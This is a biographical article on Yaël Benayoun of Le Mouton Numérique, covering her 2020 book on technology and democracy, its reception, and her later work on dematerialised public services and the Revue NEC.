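# Yaël Benayoun, co-founder of Le Mouton Numérique

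## Her training, the founding of Le Mouton Numérique and her later roles

Yaël Benayoun is a French consultant and independent researcher in the social sciences. She and Irénée Régnauld, a digital consultant and blogger, founded Le Mouton Numérique ("The Digital Sheep"), an association that seeks to open technological choices to public debate. They also published a book on technology and democracy in 2020. Benayoun later became joint editor-in-chief of the Revue NEC, a free journal on digital technology in the public interest.

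Le Mouton Numérique belongs to techno-criticism (*technocritique*), a French current of thought that treats technologies as political choices open to dispute, rather than as neutral tools or inevitable progress. A standard case is nineteenth-century machinery, which Adeline Barbin discusses in a book on democracy and technology reviewed in the French online magazine La Vie des idées. Industrial machines set the pace of work for their operators. They were also too complex for workers to maintain, so specialists took over the repairs and workers became operators with little room for initiative. Workers often tried to take back control of production, and Barbin attributes their frequent failure to the dominant ideology of progress. That explanation is disputable, since factory owners also had money and the law on their side. But it shows why techno-critics attack the idea of inevitable progress,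 because people who accept it stop asking who chose the machine and for whose benefit.

Techno-criticism of computing often concerns what users cannot see. *Technocritique(s)* (2024), a call for a symposium in Nanterre and Paris from the research centre MSH Mondes, links the apparent simplicity of digital tools to the disappearance of their infrastructure from view, which leaves users unaware of the processes and materials behind even simple devices. Techno-critics also disagree among themselves. Régnauld's *La sommation technologique* (2026) devotes one of its three parts to "troubles" within techno-criticism and the next to an emancipatory critique of technology.

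Under a French law of 1901, two or more people can form an association by pooling their knowledge or activity for a purpose other than sharing profits. If they declare it to the authorities, it gains legal personality and can then hold a bank account or apply for grants. An association may employ staff, but about 90% of French associations rely on volunteers alone, according to *Vive les bénévoles* (2024), Passerelles et Compétences' summary of an online conference on volunteering. Those who run an association usually hold an office such as president or treasurer. A co-founder is someone who helped start the association, which is not an office, and may have run it for years or left after a few months.

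### From Sciences Po to independent research

A Le Mouton Numérique brochure from about February 2017 introduced the group's founders. It described Benayoun as a researcher in political theory, the study of ideas such as power, justice and democracy, and as a student at Sciences Po Paris, a university that specialises in politics and the social sciences. She could have been writing a master's thesis or a doctorate, and this description doesn't include her specific research topic.

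Eight years later, Numérique En Commun[s]'s *Numérique et migrations* (2025), the fifth issue of the Revue NEC, describes Benayoun as a consultant and independent researcher in social sciences, co-founder of Le Mouton Numérique and host of the podcast *Questions d'asso*. The notice no longer mentions Sciences Po or political theory. It lists no degree, so it remains unknown whether she graduated and with what qualification. It also names no employer or client, so it is unclear what kind of consulting she does.

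Benayoun most likely held no university post in early 2025, and the other notices on the same page give this slight support. Several of the journal's seven editorial committee members list an institution. Clément Mabi is a lecturer at the Université de Technologie de Compiègne (UTC), while François Huguet and Zoé Aegerter are associate researchers at a university chair in public innovation. Anne-Charlotte Oriol lists no institution and describes herself in almost the same words as Benayoun, as a "consultant and independent researcher", in her case in sociology.

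She was also joint editor-in-chief of the issue that carried this notice, so she almost certainly wrote or approved it. It is therefore good evidence of how she wanted to present her work in February 2025, and decent evidence for roles that any reader could check, such as hosting a podcast. It is much weaker evidence of her qualifications, because anyone in France may use the titles "consultant" and "independent researcher" without a degree or a licence. The notice lists her roles but not when each one began, how much time it took or whether it was paid. The 2017 brochure has the same limits, since it was the founders' own publicity.

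Benayoun wrote *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* with Irénée Régnauld, according to Bortzmeyer's (2020) review of the book, dated 27 September 2020. Cairn.info, a portal for French-language journals, lists her among Régnauld's co-authors on its author page *Irénée Régnauld* and credits her with four articles. Cairn also carries magazines, so these articles show that she was publishing, but not that she was pursuing an academic career.

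Her work on digital inclusion may go back to about 2020. The Revue NEC began in spring 2023 with Numérique En Commun[s]'s *Empreinte écologique du numérique* (2023). The journal replaced a series of fourteen notebooks, the first from 2020, on local events about public-interest digital technology. In a text on the journal's origins, Benayoun and Huguet write that "we" had moved among these events for more than three years. If "we" means the two of them, both were there almost from the first notebook. It could equally mean the wider team, some of whom may have started before her.

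### Le Mouton Numérique

The founders presented a full year of activities in the brochure of February 2017, so the association existed by then, at least as a project. They set it up around a manifesto that supporters could sign. Manifestos have a long history in digital politics. ritimo's *Numérique : libérons nos pratiques !* (2025), the booklet of a French exhibition on digital practices, has a section of them that opens with John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration of the independence of cyberspace. Barlow, an American activist, wrote it against a US law that restricted speech online, and held that no government could make the internet its own. Benayoun and Régnauld had a different concern, as they wanted the public to have more say over technology.

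In 2017 the association mainly offered discussion, planning debates and film screenings at pay-what-you-want prices so that everyone could afford to attend. The year's programme covered algorithms and freedoms, education, transport, democracy, art and ecology, a wide range for a new association with two named founders. This range fits the techno-critical view that technical choices shape every part of public life and are not a specialist matter for engineers. The founders also planned an innovation prize, which is consistent with the idea that technologies are choices, since a critic who rejects some of them can favour others. Later sources don't mention a winner, so the prize may never have gone beyond the plan.

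Régnauld brought an existing readership from his blog *Mais où va le web ?* ("But where is the web going?"), which had been running since 2014, about three years before the brochure. In *About Mais où va le Web*, he describes the blog as taking part in debates about new technologies, particularly digital ones. His posts from November 2019 to February 2020 deal with calls for a moratorium on facial recognition, software that sets employees' working hours, meal-delivery platforms and the European Commission's white paper on artificial intelligence. These subjects overlap with the association's programme, especially on algorithms and freedoms. But Régnauld publishes and edits the blog himself, so his posts are not statements by Le Mouton Numérique or by Benayoun.

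In one of the posts, dated 4 March 2020, Régnauld wrote about a talk that Le Mouton Numérique had hosted on 28 January with Rémi Durand, a sociologist of science and technology. Three years after the brochure, the association was still holding public events of the kind its founders had planned, though how often it held them and how many people came cannot be determined from a single talk.

Régnauld later moved closer to academia. Cairn.info lists his affiliation as Costech, a research laboratory at UTC, where his co-author Mabi teaches. There is no comparable record of affiliations for Benayoun. In 2022 Régnauld published an article in the journal *Réseaux* on Onestla.tech, a community of people in the digital industry who criticise it from within. His 2026 book ends with a part on "technical democracy", a theme close to that of his 2020 book with Benayoun.

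Her role in running Le Mouton Numérique is unclear. The 2025 notice lists her as a co-founder but gives her no office in the association. The post on the Durand talk names the association as host but no individual organiser. She may well have chaired debates, chosen films or kept the accounts, as founders of small associations tend to do, but no dated source links her by name to any of its events or projects.

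The same notice from February 2025 is the latest dated mention of Le Mouton Numérique. It links to the association's website and gives no sign that the association had closed. This is weak evidence that the association was still active, because Benayoun would remain its co-founder even if it had stopped meeting. It is unclear whether Le Mouton Numérique still holds events in late 2026, or whether Benayoun still takes part.

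### *Questions d'asso*

Benayoun hosts the podcast *Questions d'asso*. According to DGCS's *Faciliter l'accès aux dispositifs administratifs pour les bénévoles du social* (2024), each episode brings together an association and an expert to discuss how associations work and what they are for, and about 600 people listen to each one. The report is by a working group at DGCS, the French government's directorate for social cohesion, that wanted to make official procedures easier for volunteers in social care. The group interviewed several associations by telephone, including the one that produces the podcast.

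In the interview, a speaker for the podcast *Questions d'asso* valued the freedom of associations because it lets them experiment, but said the state does not always welcome it. According to the speaker, officials suspect associations of pretending not to understand the rules. The speaker replied that associations do fail to understand some of them, especially on accounting and legal matters, and that some choose to test other models, which can work better. Another recurring question for the podcast was how to train people to lead an association. The report does not name the speaker, so these views can be attributed to the podcast's producers as a group, but not safely to Benayoun herself.

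Volunteers who answered the working group's questionnaire had similar trouble with official procedures. Of the 37 who rated their dealings with the administration, 27 were satisfied or very satisfied, but most of those 27 also reported difficulties. Respondents said the procedures took a lot of time and energy, and that dealings went best when they had a known contact who would listen. The survey had only 53 respondents, most of them over 50, so it is weak evidence about French volunteers in general, but it suggests that the podcast deals with a practical problem.

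The dates of Benayoun's involvement in *Questions d'asso* are uncertain. The podcast existed by 2024, when the working group spoke to its producers, and Numérique En Commun[s] lists her as its host in February 2025, but neither source gives the date of the first episode or of her first appearance. Her notice mentions only the hosting, so it is also unclear whether she helped found the association behind the podcast or holds an office there.

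## The 2020 book on technology and democracy

Benayoun and Régnauld published *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technology everywhere, democracy nowhere") with FYP Éditions in 2020. Its subtitle is a plea for technological choices to become everyone's business. They argue that the claim that nobody can stop progress removes technology from politics, and that common remedies such as ethics charters then address details of a project without questioning the project itself. They also argue that citizens are able to deliberate on technical choices, and support this with five accounts of real participation at the end of the book.

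Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer, discussed all three steps in his September 2020 review. He shares the authors' aim and agrees most with their first step, but he objects to much of the way they argue their case. Neither author is known to have answered him. Régnauld had discussed several of the same points five days earlier, in an interview with the French economics magazine Alternatives Économiques (2020). He gave the interview alone, so his answers are his own, except where he describes what "our book" proposes.

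### The claim that nobody can stop progress

The book gives several examples of people presenting a technology as beyond discussion. Bortzmeyer calls this way of talking anti-political as well as anti-democratic, because it denies that there is any choice to make. He also points out that politicians' common claim that France must "catch up" undermines itself. A country can only fall behind if somebody there has slowed the technology down, so it must be possible to stop progress.

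In the interview, Régnauld applied the argument to 5G mobile networks, which France was about to deploy. Promoters of 5G said the country needed it because mobile data use would keep rising. Régnauld replied that such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, presumably because people use more data once operators have built the capacity. He also rejected the claim that 5G would bring factories back to France. He told Alternatives Économiques that bringing industry back is a political choice, and that making it depend on a mobile network is technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how society develops.

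Engineers can accept this step too. Seven months before his review, Bortzmeyer (2020) wrote in *À propos du débat sur la 5G* that no physical or social law made 5G inevitable. What laboratories invent depends on research fashions and funding, and somebody has to approve the heavy investment needed for deployment. Voters can weigh the disadvantages of refusing a standard, even if a defender of inevitability could object that one country has little choice once the rest of the world adopts it.

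Bortzmeyer's main complaint about this part is that it groups very different conflicts together. He argues that Amazon warehouse staff who protest their working conditions are fighting exploitation, and that it makes no difference that Amazon counts as a "tech" company. Uber drivers want the legal status of employees. Opponents of Linky, the French smart electricity meter, object to a device. He adds that even the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, were fighting unemployment and poverty more than machinery. Calling all these people "anti-tech" hides what each group wants.

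There is a reasonable reply to this criticism, though it does not come from Benayoun or her co-author. In a warehouse where software sets the pace of work, or a taxi service where an app sets the fares, the technology is part of the working conditions. Like the opponents of the meter, the workers have to live with a system that somebody else chose. This justifies discussing the conflicts in one book, but it does not make them one movement. Bortzmeyer is right that the remedies differ, since Uber drivers could win employee status without any change to the app.

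He also finds that the authors sometimes treat technology as if it acted by itself, when they write that a particular technology will have particular consequences. He considers this dangerous because it can take the politics out of the debate, which is what the authors accuse their opponents of doing. Cars, for example, did not spread on their own, since people decided to dismantle railway lines in their favour.

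Régnauld partly answers this objection in his interview. He said that technologies do not arise by themselves according to laws of evolution, and that groups with different political visions struggle over how to define and deploy them. He therefore agrees with Bortzmeyer on the principle, and the objection is that the book doesn't always keep to it. But Régnauld also told Alternatives Économiques that a technology, once deployed, confirms and even widens the political and cultural horizon of its promoters. That claim needs some account of how a device can have effects without being an agent.

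The philosopher Adeline Barbin later argued, in a passage quoted by La Vie des idées, that techniques are "co-productive of our relationship with the world" because they define which interactions are possible. On this view, people choose a technology, which then makes some later choices easier and others harder. Bortzmeyer accepts something similar when he remarks that nobody could run nuclear power stations as small local ventures. The book's predictions are therefore defensible if they concern what a technology makes easier, but much less so if they concern what it will inevitably do.

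### Ethics charters, advertising screens and driverless cars

The second part of the book examines the usual answers to criticism of technology, above all the call for "ethical tech". According to Bortzmeyer's review, discussions of ethics often work as a smokescreen, with people arguing at length over one detail as though the rest of the project posed no problem. He adds that even companies with the worst practices have ethics charters and seminars, so the public can learn very little from a charter.

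The authors' example is a type of digital advertising screen that collects personal data from people who walk past. The French debate about these screens was over whether the tracking was ethical and whether it complied with data protection law. The authors argue that this debate avoided the more basic question of whether the screens are a good idea, given that they use electricity and capture the attention of passers-by who never asked to see them.

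A debate limited to personal data can leave most of the project in place even if the critics win it completely. If the operator removes the sensors, every objection about personal data disappears, and the company can truthfully say that it has listened to its critics. But the screen is still there, using power and distracting people in the street.

A campaign in Mulhouse, in eastern France, is an example of the wider debate. The campaign document *Pourquoi dire non aux écrans publicitaires dans nos rues* (2019) counted almost forty digital advertising panels in the urban area and attributed them to a gap in the municipal advertising rules. The campaigners argued that the panels harmed the environment, residents' surroundings and local businesses, and hindered the reduction of inequality. The municipalities were replacing their separate rules with a joint set, due for approval in 2020, so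 the campaigners could try to influence local politicians' decision on whether to have the screens at all.

This example is probably the most convincing part of the book's case, but it doesn't show that debates about details are useless. Data protection law gives citizens rights they can enforce against a company, whereas often no court or council has to decide whether a technology is a good idea. A strict enough rule on data could also lead to a screen's removal by making it unprofitable. The authors' argument is stronger if they mean that ethics and data protection should not be the only questions.

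Driverless cars are another example. Much of the public discussion is about whose life a car should put at risk in the split second before a crash. This is a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to save when someone must die. Bortzmeyer agrees that the puzzle is a distraction, but he criticizes the book for giving it far more attention than it deserves. Human drivers hardly ever have enough reliable information to weigh lives before an accident. A car may have more information and can calculate faster, but he doubts that it would often face such a clear-cut dilemma either. Meanwhile, nobody discusses the problems of using cars at all.

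Bortzmeyer is applying the authors' own test to their book, and on this example he seems to be right. A manufacturer does make choices about risk when it writes the car's instructions, with time to think them through, and the public may want a say in the car's general behaviour, such as how fast it drives near a school. But that is a poor defence of long discussions about rare dilemmas.

### 5G

The authors discuss 5G, a highly topical subject at the time, at greater length than any other case in this part. The French telecoms regulator, Arcep, announced in its press pack *Modalités et conditions d'attribution des fréquences dans la « bande cœur »* (2020) that an auction of 5G frequencies would start on 29 September 2020, two days after the date of Bortzmeyer's review. The auction would settle how much of the 3.4–3.8 GHz band each operator received, and the licences came with obligations.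 It was the second part of a procedure that had begun in late 2019, so the state was well on its way to deployment before most of the public argument took place.

Bortzmeyer regrets that the book does not seriously discuss the arguments about 5G, apart from the one about health, which he says the authors rightly dismiss. His own article of February 2020 gives an idea of what he missed:

- **Speed.** The mobile link is only one part of the chain between a phone and a website. If the website itself is slow, a faster link changes little.
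- **Espionage.** Critics feared that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei could spy on traffic. Bortzmeyer doubts that other suppliers are any safer, and recommends encrypting messages from end to end whatever the network.
- **Energy.** 5G signals have a shorter range, so operators need more base stations, but each station uses less power. He did not know which effect was larger. He expected people to replace their phones, which matters because making a device does more environmental harm than using it.

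Bortzmeyer also disputes the idea, which he attributes to the authors and to both camps in the debate, that 5G is a major issue for the whole of society. *La question de la 5G mérite-t-elle autant de passions ?* (Bortzmeyer, 2020), written with the participation of the researcher Francesca Musiani, argues that 5G is only a way of connecting to a network on which people will do the same things as before. Facebook collects as much data over 4G as over 5G, and surveillance cameras already exist. One real novelty, "network slicing", was almost absent from the debate. It lets an operator run several virtual networks over one physical connection, which makes it easier to sell a minimal basic service alongside better and more expensive ones. This could threaten net neutrality, the principle that operators treat all internet traffic alike. He also thinks the noise about 5G drew limited public attention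 away from matters such as the state's contracts with Microsoft in education, health and defence.

Régnauld had said in the interview that every technology is a matter for society because it embodies a political and cultural outlook, and that 5G stood for a fully digital society that more and more people distrusted. He traced the distrust to Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, disinformation on social networks and the difficulty of using public services that exist only online. He also said that because France has to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to a sixth by 2050, its citizens should ask whether 5G helps with that, and how.

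This does not fully answer the objection. If every technology is a matter for society, that cannot explain why 5G deserves more attention than the Microsoft contracts. A better reason, which neither author gives, is that the state was about to hand out licences and could still attach conditions, so public debate was more likely to change something then than after the auction. The emissions test is a useful start on the technical arguments, but it does not address the questions about speed, security and net neutrality.

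### How citizens could decide

The last part of the book turns to solutions, and Bortzmeyer finds it both the most interesting and the most delicate. It first calls for citizens to regain confidence that they can change things. It argues that they should be able to accept one technology, hesitate over another and refuse a third, rather than reject technology on principle. One test they should apply is whether a technology favours authoritarian tendencies or democracy.

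The general idea was not new. Topçu's review of a 2015 collection, *Yves-Claude Lequin et Pierre Lamard (dir.), Éléments de démocratie technique*, describes "technical democracy" as a notion that flourished from the 1990s onwards. It still had advocates after the 5G debate. According to Books & Ideas (2025), Barbin's 2024 book argues that a democracy of techniques is desirable and possible, and disputes the belief among political and scientific elites that experts should decide.

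Bortzmeyer doubts that anyone can apply the book's test in advance. The consequences of a technology often surprise even its creators, and they change over time. People debating the internet publicly before its deployment would probably not have foreseen what happened, and nothing in the internet of the 1980s made today's Facebook inevitable. The internet has since helped both protesters and the police who watch them, so citizens who applied the test in 1985 could have defended either answer.

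However, the promoters of a technology also rely on uncertain forecasts. Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques that nobody knew exactly what would happen if France did without 5G, and called this "the forbidden question". He also thought it legitimate to hesitate over a network whose effects on the climate nobody could state precisely. That is an argument for taking time, but waiting cannot reveal every effect, because some only appear once millions of people use a technology. By then it is expensive to change course, a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. The practical answer is to revisit the decision as effects become visible, which requires a body that still exists several years later.

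The book's main model is the citizens' conference, which brings citizens together to consider a specific subject. The organisers sometimes choose them by lot. Bortzmeyer grants that its great advantage is letting participants learn about the subject before they give an opinion. This matters to him because he sees ignorance as one of the main limits of representative democracy: a person who has studied a question has the same vote as one who hasn't watched a single video about it. He thinks it was absurd for an opinion poll to ask people whether chloroquine worked against Covid-19, because nobody knew how much effort the respondents had made to find out.

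Finally, he objects that the book never makes this demand for knowledge explicit. He doesn't want to leave decisions to professionals, which he would call technocracy, and he says politicians are often as ignorant as other citizens. But he thinks anyone who decides on a technical subject, or even discusses it, should learn something about it first.

Régnauld's interview suggests that he would accept much of this. He recommended the formats of the Commission nationale du débat public, the French public body that organises debates on large projects, because they bring citizens together with experts, politicians and industry. He thinks they raise the level of debate and tend to limit conspiracy theories. He opposed a referendum on 5G because it would force a yes-or-no answer on a complex subject, when there were several ways to deploy the network. So the method largely answers Bortzmeyer, even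 if the book doesn't state the principle. The answer is incomplete because people who don't take part will judge the participants' conclusions without having heard the evidence, and because whoever picks the experts has a good deal of influence over what the participants learn.

The 5G case showed that a well-informed panel can also be powerless. The Citizens' Convention on Climate, a panel of 150 people drawn by lot, had asked for a moratorium on 5G. President Emmanuel Macron had said he accepted all but three of its proposals, and the moratorium was not one of them. The government went ahead with the 5G auction anyway. Ruffin (2020), a left-wing member of parliament, asked the prime minister in a written question whether he intended to respect the convention the government itself had set up. Régnauld called the decision destructive for democracy and said it made people wonder what such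 conventions were for.

This is why, Régnauld explained, "our book" proposes a permanent assembly of citizens drawn by lot, with real powers. Since he presented this as the book's position, it is fair to attribute it to Benayoun too. A permanent assembly could also reopen a decision when unexpected effects appeared, which would help address Bortzmeyer's point about unpredictability, though Régnauld did not make this argument. He did not explain in the interview what the assembly's powers would be, or what would happen if it disagreed with parliament. These are large gaps, because voters could not remove the assembly's members the way they can remove members of parliament.

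The five real cases of participation described at the end of the book support the more modest claim that ordinary people can sometimes deliberate on technical subjects. They can't show how often such deliberation goes well, since the authors chose which cases to include. Bortzmeyer found the accounts interesting and took them as evidence that the future is not decided in advance.

### Reception and Régnauld's later book

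Few responses to the book can be traced, but they vary. Bortzmeyer's review is critical and takes the book seriously. An interview in Alternatives Économiques brought the book to a general readership, and a Portuguese translation of the interview appeared on a Brazilian institute's site one day later. In both versions, Régnauld presents the book and Benayoun is mentioned only as its co-author.

The Conseil national du numérique, a French government advisory body on digital issues, also lists the book in the annex to *De l'expression à l'action, la démocratie à l'épreuve du fait numérique* (2021), part of its work on democracy. The annex's bibliography contains forty books, including works by Jürgen Habermas, Elinor Ostrom and Pierre Bourdieu. The listing shows that someone at the council knew the book and thought it relevant, but not that it changed the council's views. The annex's table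 of contents also includes an entry for a list of people the council met, but the document doesn't contain that list, so it is unknown whether Benayoun was one of them.

Some of the book's concerns have since appeared in official publications. Arcep (2025), a note by the regulator that ran the 5G auction, has a section on initiatives that take account of people's concerns and help them to "choose their digital technology". There is no evidence that the book influenced this. A user who chooses among services also has much less power than an assembly that can refuse a network.

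Régnauld developed the argument further on his own in *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique, 2026). He argues mainly for democratic control over the design of technology as well as its deployment. In his view, society should reduce what it needs to reduce and give the rest purposes that people have openly debated. He looks to trade unions, public services and local authorities to bring this about, and he wants a right not to digitise some activities, or to reverse their digitisation. He also proposes social ownership of essential infrastructure under democratic control. He disagrees with techno-critics who see a halt or moratorium as the only answer to artificial intelligence and leave unchallenged the capitalist order that finances it. He notes that the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI, and considers it too late to argue that such systems simply do not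 work. Nothing indicates whether Benayoun shares these views.

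## Her public statements and her work as a journal editor

The statements that can be traced to Benayoun alone are mostly about dematerialisation (*dématérialisation*), public services' replacement of counters and paper forms with online procedures. She gave her views at a round table in around 2023 and in articles published under her name in the Revue NEC.

### The Fonda round table

In *Numérisation de la société*, Benayoun, Comblez and Marti discuss whether public services can go online without becoming inhuman, and how citizens could have more influence over technology. Fonda, a think tank that works with French associations, organised the round table during a study day on civic engagement. Valérie Comblez represents a federation of social centres in northern France, and Pierre-Antoine Marti researches how fiction imagines the future. Hannah Olivetti of Fonda chaired and wrote up the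 discussion. Benayoun read the text before publication, so it is good evidence of her views even if it doesn't reproduce her exact words.

The text has no date. Marti mentions Bard, a chatbot that Google announced in February 2023 and renamed Gemini a year later, so the discussion probably took place in 2023 or early 2024. The start of that range is more certain than the end, because people often keep using an old name.

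Benayoun began by pointing out that the French use *le numérique*, "the digital", as a single label for things that are very different, both technically and socially, such as the internet, artificial intelligence, office software and a government portal. When these are treated as one thing, a person who objects to a compulsory online form can look like an opponent of the internet.

She thought the singular was still useful for naming one problem, the "implicit" obligation to connect. In practice, people must be online to exercise their rights, although nobody openly decided that they must.

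Comblez had described the problem mainly as one of skills and equipment. She cited the French statistical office, Insee, which found that 15.4% of the population was affected by *illectronisme* in 2021, meaning that they lacked basic digital skills or did not use the internet. Her federation responded with a project that began in 2018 and would eventually involve 66 employees in 48 centres helping residents become independent online. Benayoun did not reject such help, but she objected that people usually approach the subject through skills alone, when it is also a political choice.

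There is good evidence that skills are only part of the problem, since some people have no fixed internet connection at home and a computer course doesn't pay for one. In Numérique En Commun[s]'s first issue, Emmanuel Vergès quotes a 2022 report by the Défenseur des droits, the French public ombudsman, in which about 40% of people without a qualification had no such connection, compared with 15% of the whole population.

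In a testimony in Numérique En Commun[s]'s migration issue, Gloria Menayame Makiese, a lawyer who came to France as a student in 2015, says she has no trouble using a computer. She applied to renew her residence permit two months before it expired and still spent five months without one, which she blames on bugs, slow processing and rigid online procedures. Better digital skills would not have helped her, but her case does not prove that the website caused the whole delay, since paper files can also be processed slowly.

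### Residence-permit appointments

Benayoun's main example of a political choice was the online booking system for residence-permit renewals in Seine-Saint-Denis, a *département* just north-east of Paris. She said the prefecture, the local office of the central state, put only 100 appointments online each month. Applicants had to take repeated screenshots to prove they had looked for a slot and found none. She described this as a policy of restricting access to rights.

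The figure of a hundred appointments a month is doubtful. Benayoun and colleagues give no source for it, and no official or association count is available to confirm it. It would mean 1,200 appointments a year in a *département* of about 1.6 million people with one of the highest proportions of immigrants in France, which seems far too low for all renewals. She may have meant a single category of permit, or only the applications that still required an appointment after others had moved to a national website.

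There is better evidence for the shortage itself. La Cimade, an association that defends migrants' rights, tested online booking at prefectures in 2016 and campaigned against it for keeping foreigners away from the counter. Nayan NK, the founder of an association that helps migrants, says in Numérique En Commun[s]'s migration issue that the booking site always shows slots as unavailable, and that an informal market sells appointments for €1,000 to €1,200. Both accounts come from organisations that side with applicants, and neither measures the shortage in Seine-Saint-Denis. But such a market would be hard to explain if appointments were easy to get.

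The example strongly supports her argument even without the number. Even an applicant with excellent digital skills cannot book an appointment when none are available, and how many the administration offers depends on staff and budgets. The website makes the queue harder for everyone else to see, but it is not the root cause of the shortage, because a prefecture could also ration appointments by telephone or at the door.

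### Self-checkouts

Benayoun made a similar argument about private companies, using the example of supermarket self-checkouts. She said the French business press widely covered their expansion from 2018 onwards, and presented them as inevitable and as a way to relieve cashiers of hard work. She replied that the machines already existed, and that supermarkets added more of them because they compete fiercely with one another and were responding to Amazon's launch of a shop without cashiers.

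The dates fit, since Amazon opened its first such shop to the public in Seattle in January 2018, but they don't establish the supermarkets' motive. The supermarkets also stood to save on wages, and some French shops used the machines to stay open on Sunday afternoons, when the law limits staffing. These motives are compatible with her main point that managers made a commercial decision and the press described it as the march of progress. The 2020 book had criticised the same way of talking.

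She also said that the work was as hard as before or harder, with cashiers now standing all day to watch six machines and customers no longer greeting them. She cited no survey of cashiers, and the comparison is difficult because seated cashiers lift goods and repeat the same movements for hours. Her description gives reason to doubt that the machines benefited staff, but it does not establish whether the job became worse overall.

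Benayoun saw the underlying question as who sets the norms for using a technology, and she answered that industry mostly does, according to the state of the market. Marti agreed that designers have the most influence, but added that governments, companies that adopt a technology, legislators and civil society also have some. His view fits the residence-permit case better, because there the state itself decided how people would have to apply.

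### Artificial intelligence and material costs

Marti did most of the talking about artificial intelligence. He explained generative AI, and Olivetti asked him whether AI might one day take power over humans. He answered that a computer is just a machine, but added that he hoped general AI, as capable as humans or more so, would never arrive. Benayoun did not answer that question, and the text does not indicate her opinion on it.

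When Olivetti asked what other issues these technologies raise, Benayoun mentioned working conditions in the mining and refining of minerals for phones, computers and hybrid cars, the large amounts of water that mining uses and pollutes, and the low price that companies pay for labour and resources. The text loosely calls these minerals rare earths, although lithium, cobalt and nickel, which many batteries need, are not rare earths, but this error doesn't affect her point about mining. Her remarks apply to digital equipment in general, while Marti added the energy use of AI and the underpaid workers in Kenya who moderate it.

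### Paying users to take part in design

Benayoun saw some benefits in digital technology. She said that it had helped movements such as #MeToo and Black Lives Matter to organise, and that groups of disabled people had taken up social networks because demonstrations and office meetings were difficult for them. She also wanted people to campaign about technology itself, as she said popular education movements, free-software advocates and feminist groups reclaiming technical knowledge already did.

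She proposed bringing users into discussions about a technology early and paying them to take part. At present, she said, citizens join only once a service is already online. Without payment, many could not take part at all. Paying them is a sensible answer to a real bias, because designers attend such meetings as part of their job, while a cashier or a permit applicant may lose a day's wages.

Paying users does not guarantee them any power, however. An administration can pay users for their opinions and then ignore them, or choose users who are unlikely to object. The proposal is also more modest than the permanent citizens' assembly in the 2020 book, which would have had real powers. An assembly could decide whether to build a system and paid users could help design it, but Benayoun did not connect the two ideas at the round table.

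She ended by warning that excessive or passive use of devices can damage reading, writing, imagination and creativity. She offered no evidence for this, and it is somewhat inconsistent with her opening remark that "the digital" covers very different things. Reading a long article online and watching short videos for hours are unlikely to have the same effect.

No op-eds, broadcasts or parliamentary hearings can be traced to her with a date and an outlet, although she may well have contributed to some, since a book she co-wrote received national coverage. Texts signed only by Le Mouton Numérique, such as its manifesto, are weaker evidence of her opinions because it is unclear who drafted them.

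### The Revue NEC

The Revue NEC grew out of events called Numérique en Commun[s], which have brought together officials, social workers, digital trainers and others across France since 2018. The journal replaced its earlier notebooks with themed issues, which its editors planned to publish three times a year under an open licence.

The journal covers public-interest digital technology (*numérique d'intérêt général*), a French policy term for digital tools and services designed to serve the public. Each issue carries the same statement of purpose, that digital inclusion is a demand on the technology of the future, not a response to too many people having fallen behind. Benayoun made a similar argument at the round table.

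Numérique En Commun[s]'s *Santé & numérique* (2023) is the second issue, and Numérique En Commun[s]'s *Illettrisme et inclusion numérique* (2024) is the third. Benayoun's role changed over the first five:

| Issue | Date | Theme | Benayoun's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2023 | Ecological footprint of digital technology | One of seven authors |
| 2 | Autumn 2023 | Health | Director of the issue |
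| 3 | Summer 2024 | Illiteracy and digital inclusion | Unknown |
| 4 | By February 2025 | Video games | Unknown |
| 5 | February 2025 | Migration | Joint editor-in-chief and author of two articles |

François Huguet was the sole editor-in-chief of the first issue and the only person to sign its text on the journal's origins. The version with Benayoun's signature appeared later, so the "we" in that text is poor evidence that she had been involved since 2020. She became joint editor-in-chief between May 2023 and February 2025. The migration issue is the latest that can be traced, and it is unclear whether the journal continued.

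In her signed editorial for the health issue, she wrote that industrialisation gave medicine new techniques in the nineteenth century but also brought in economic interests and an organised loss of practical and community knowledge. In her account, online forums and email later let patients share medical knowledge and defend their rights, creating a counterweight to doctors and pharmaceutical lobbies. She dates this change to the 1980s, which is early, since most of the public came online from the 1990s. As at the round table, she treats technology as something that can concentrate or spread power, depending on who organises it.

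Numérique En Commun[s]'s health issue then turns from predictions to existing services, with articles on remote consultations, the disputes over Mon Espace Santé, the state's online health record, and an application that helps patients keep to a treatment. Benayoun noted that both medical staff and patients needed help with such tools, and that keeping sensitive data online strained medical confidentiality.

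### Her article on the residence-permit portal

Articles in the migration issue end with their author's initials, and two are signed "yb". The longer one is an investigation of the Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France (ANEF), the national portal through which foreigners apply for residence permits and other documents. Benayoun's title calls it an "infernal machine" for producing situations without rights. The article is her most detailed case for treating online procedures as political choices.

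The government launched the project in 2014 to put every procedure for foreigners fully online. About 80% were available by early 2025. Benayoun argues that problems were known long before the portal became compulsory. Difficulties had appeared in the asylum section by 2018, and both the state's own digital directorate and the Défenseur des droits had intervened by 2020. The government still made the portal compulsory by decree in March 2021. Five organisations challenged the decree, and in June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, partly annulled it. The Interior Ministry then had to provide an alternative for people who could not use the portal.

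According to Benayoun, most prefectures now have such alternatives on paper, but they rarely work. Young people on civic service often staff the help points and can do little more than show applicants where to click. She also lists faults in the portal itself:

- **Basic functions.** Applicants cannot correct an application or pursue several procedures at once, and a limit on file size can prevent them from uploading all the required documents.
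- **Missing cases.** The portal has no procedure for the children of people with international protection who turn 18. They have to ask a judge for an urgent order to get a permit.
- **Security.** Associations reported that a violent partner could easily take over a victim's account, and that the victim had difficulty getting it back.
- **Temporary certificates.** The portal issues a document to cover the wait for a decision, but many public bodies, banks and landlords do not accept it.

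A footnote qualifies the last point. In it, Benoît Rey, a lawyer at the Défenseur des droits, explains that the national benefit funds had issued instructions on the certificates, though local offices applied them unevenly, and that the rules for the employment service had been in place since 2021. Benayoun printed this correction even though it makes her own sentence look too sweeping, which counts in favour of her reliability. But she relies heavily on Rey and on two staff members of a federation of solidarity organisations. She quotes ministry documents, but nobody from the ministry or from Wavestone, Capgemini and Accenture, which held the contract for the portal.

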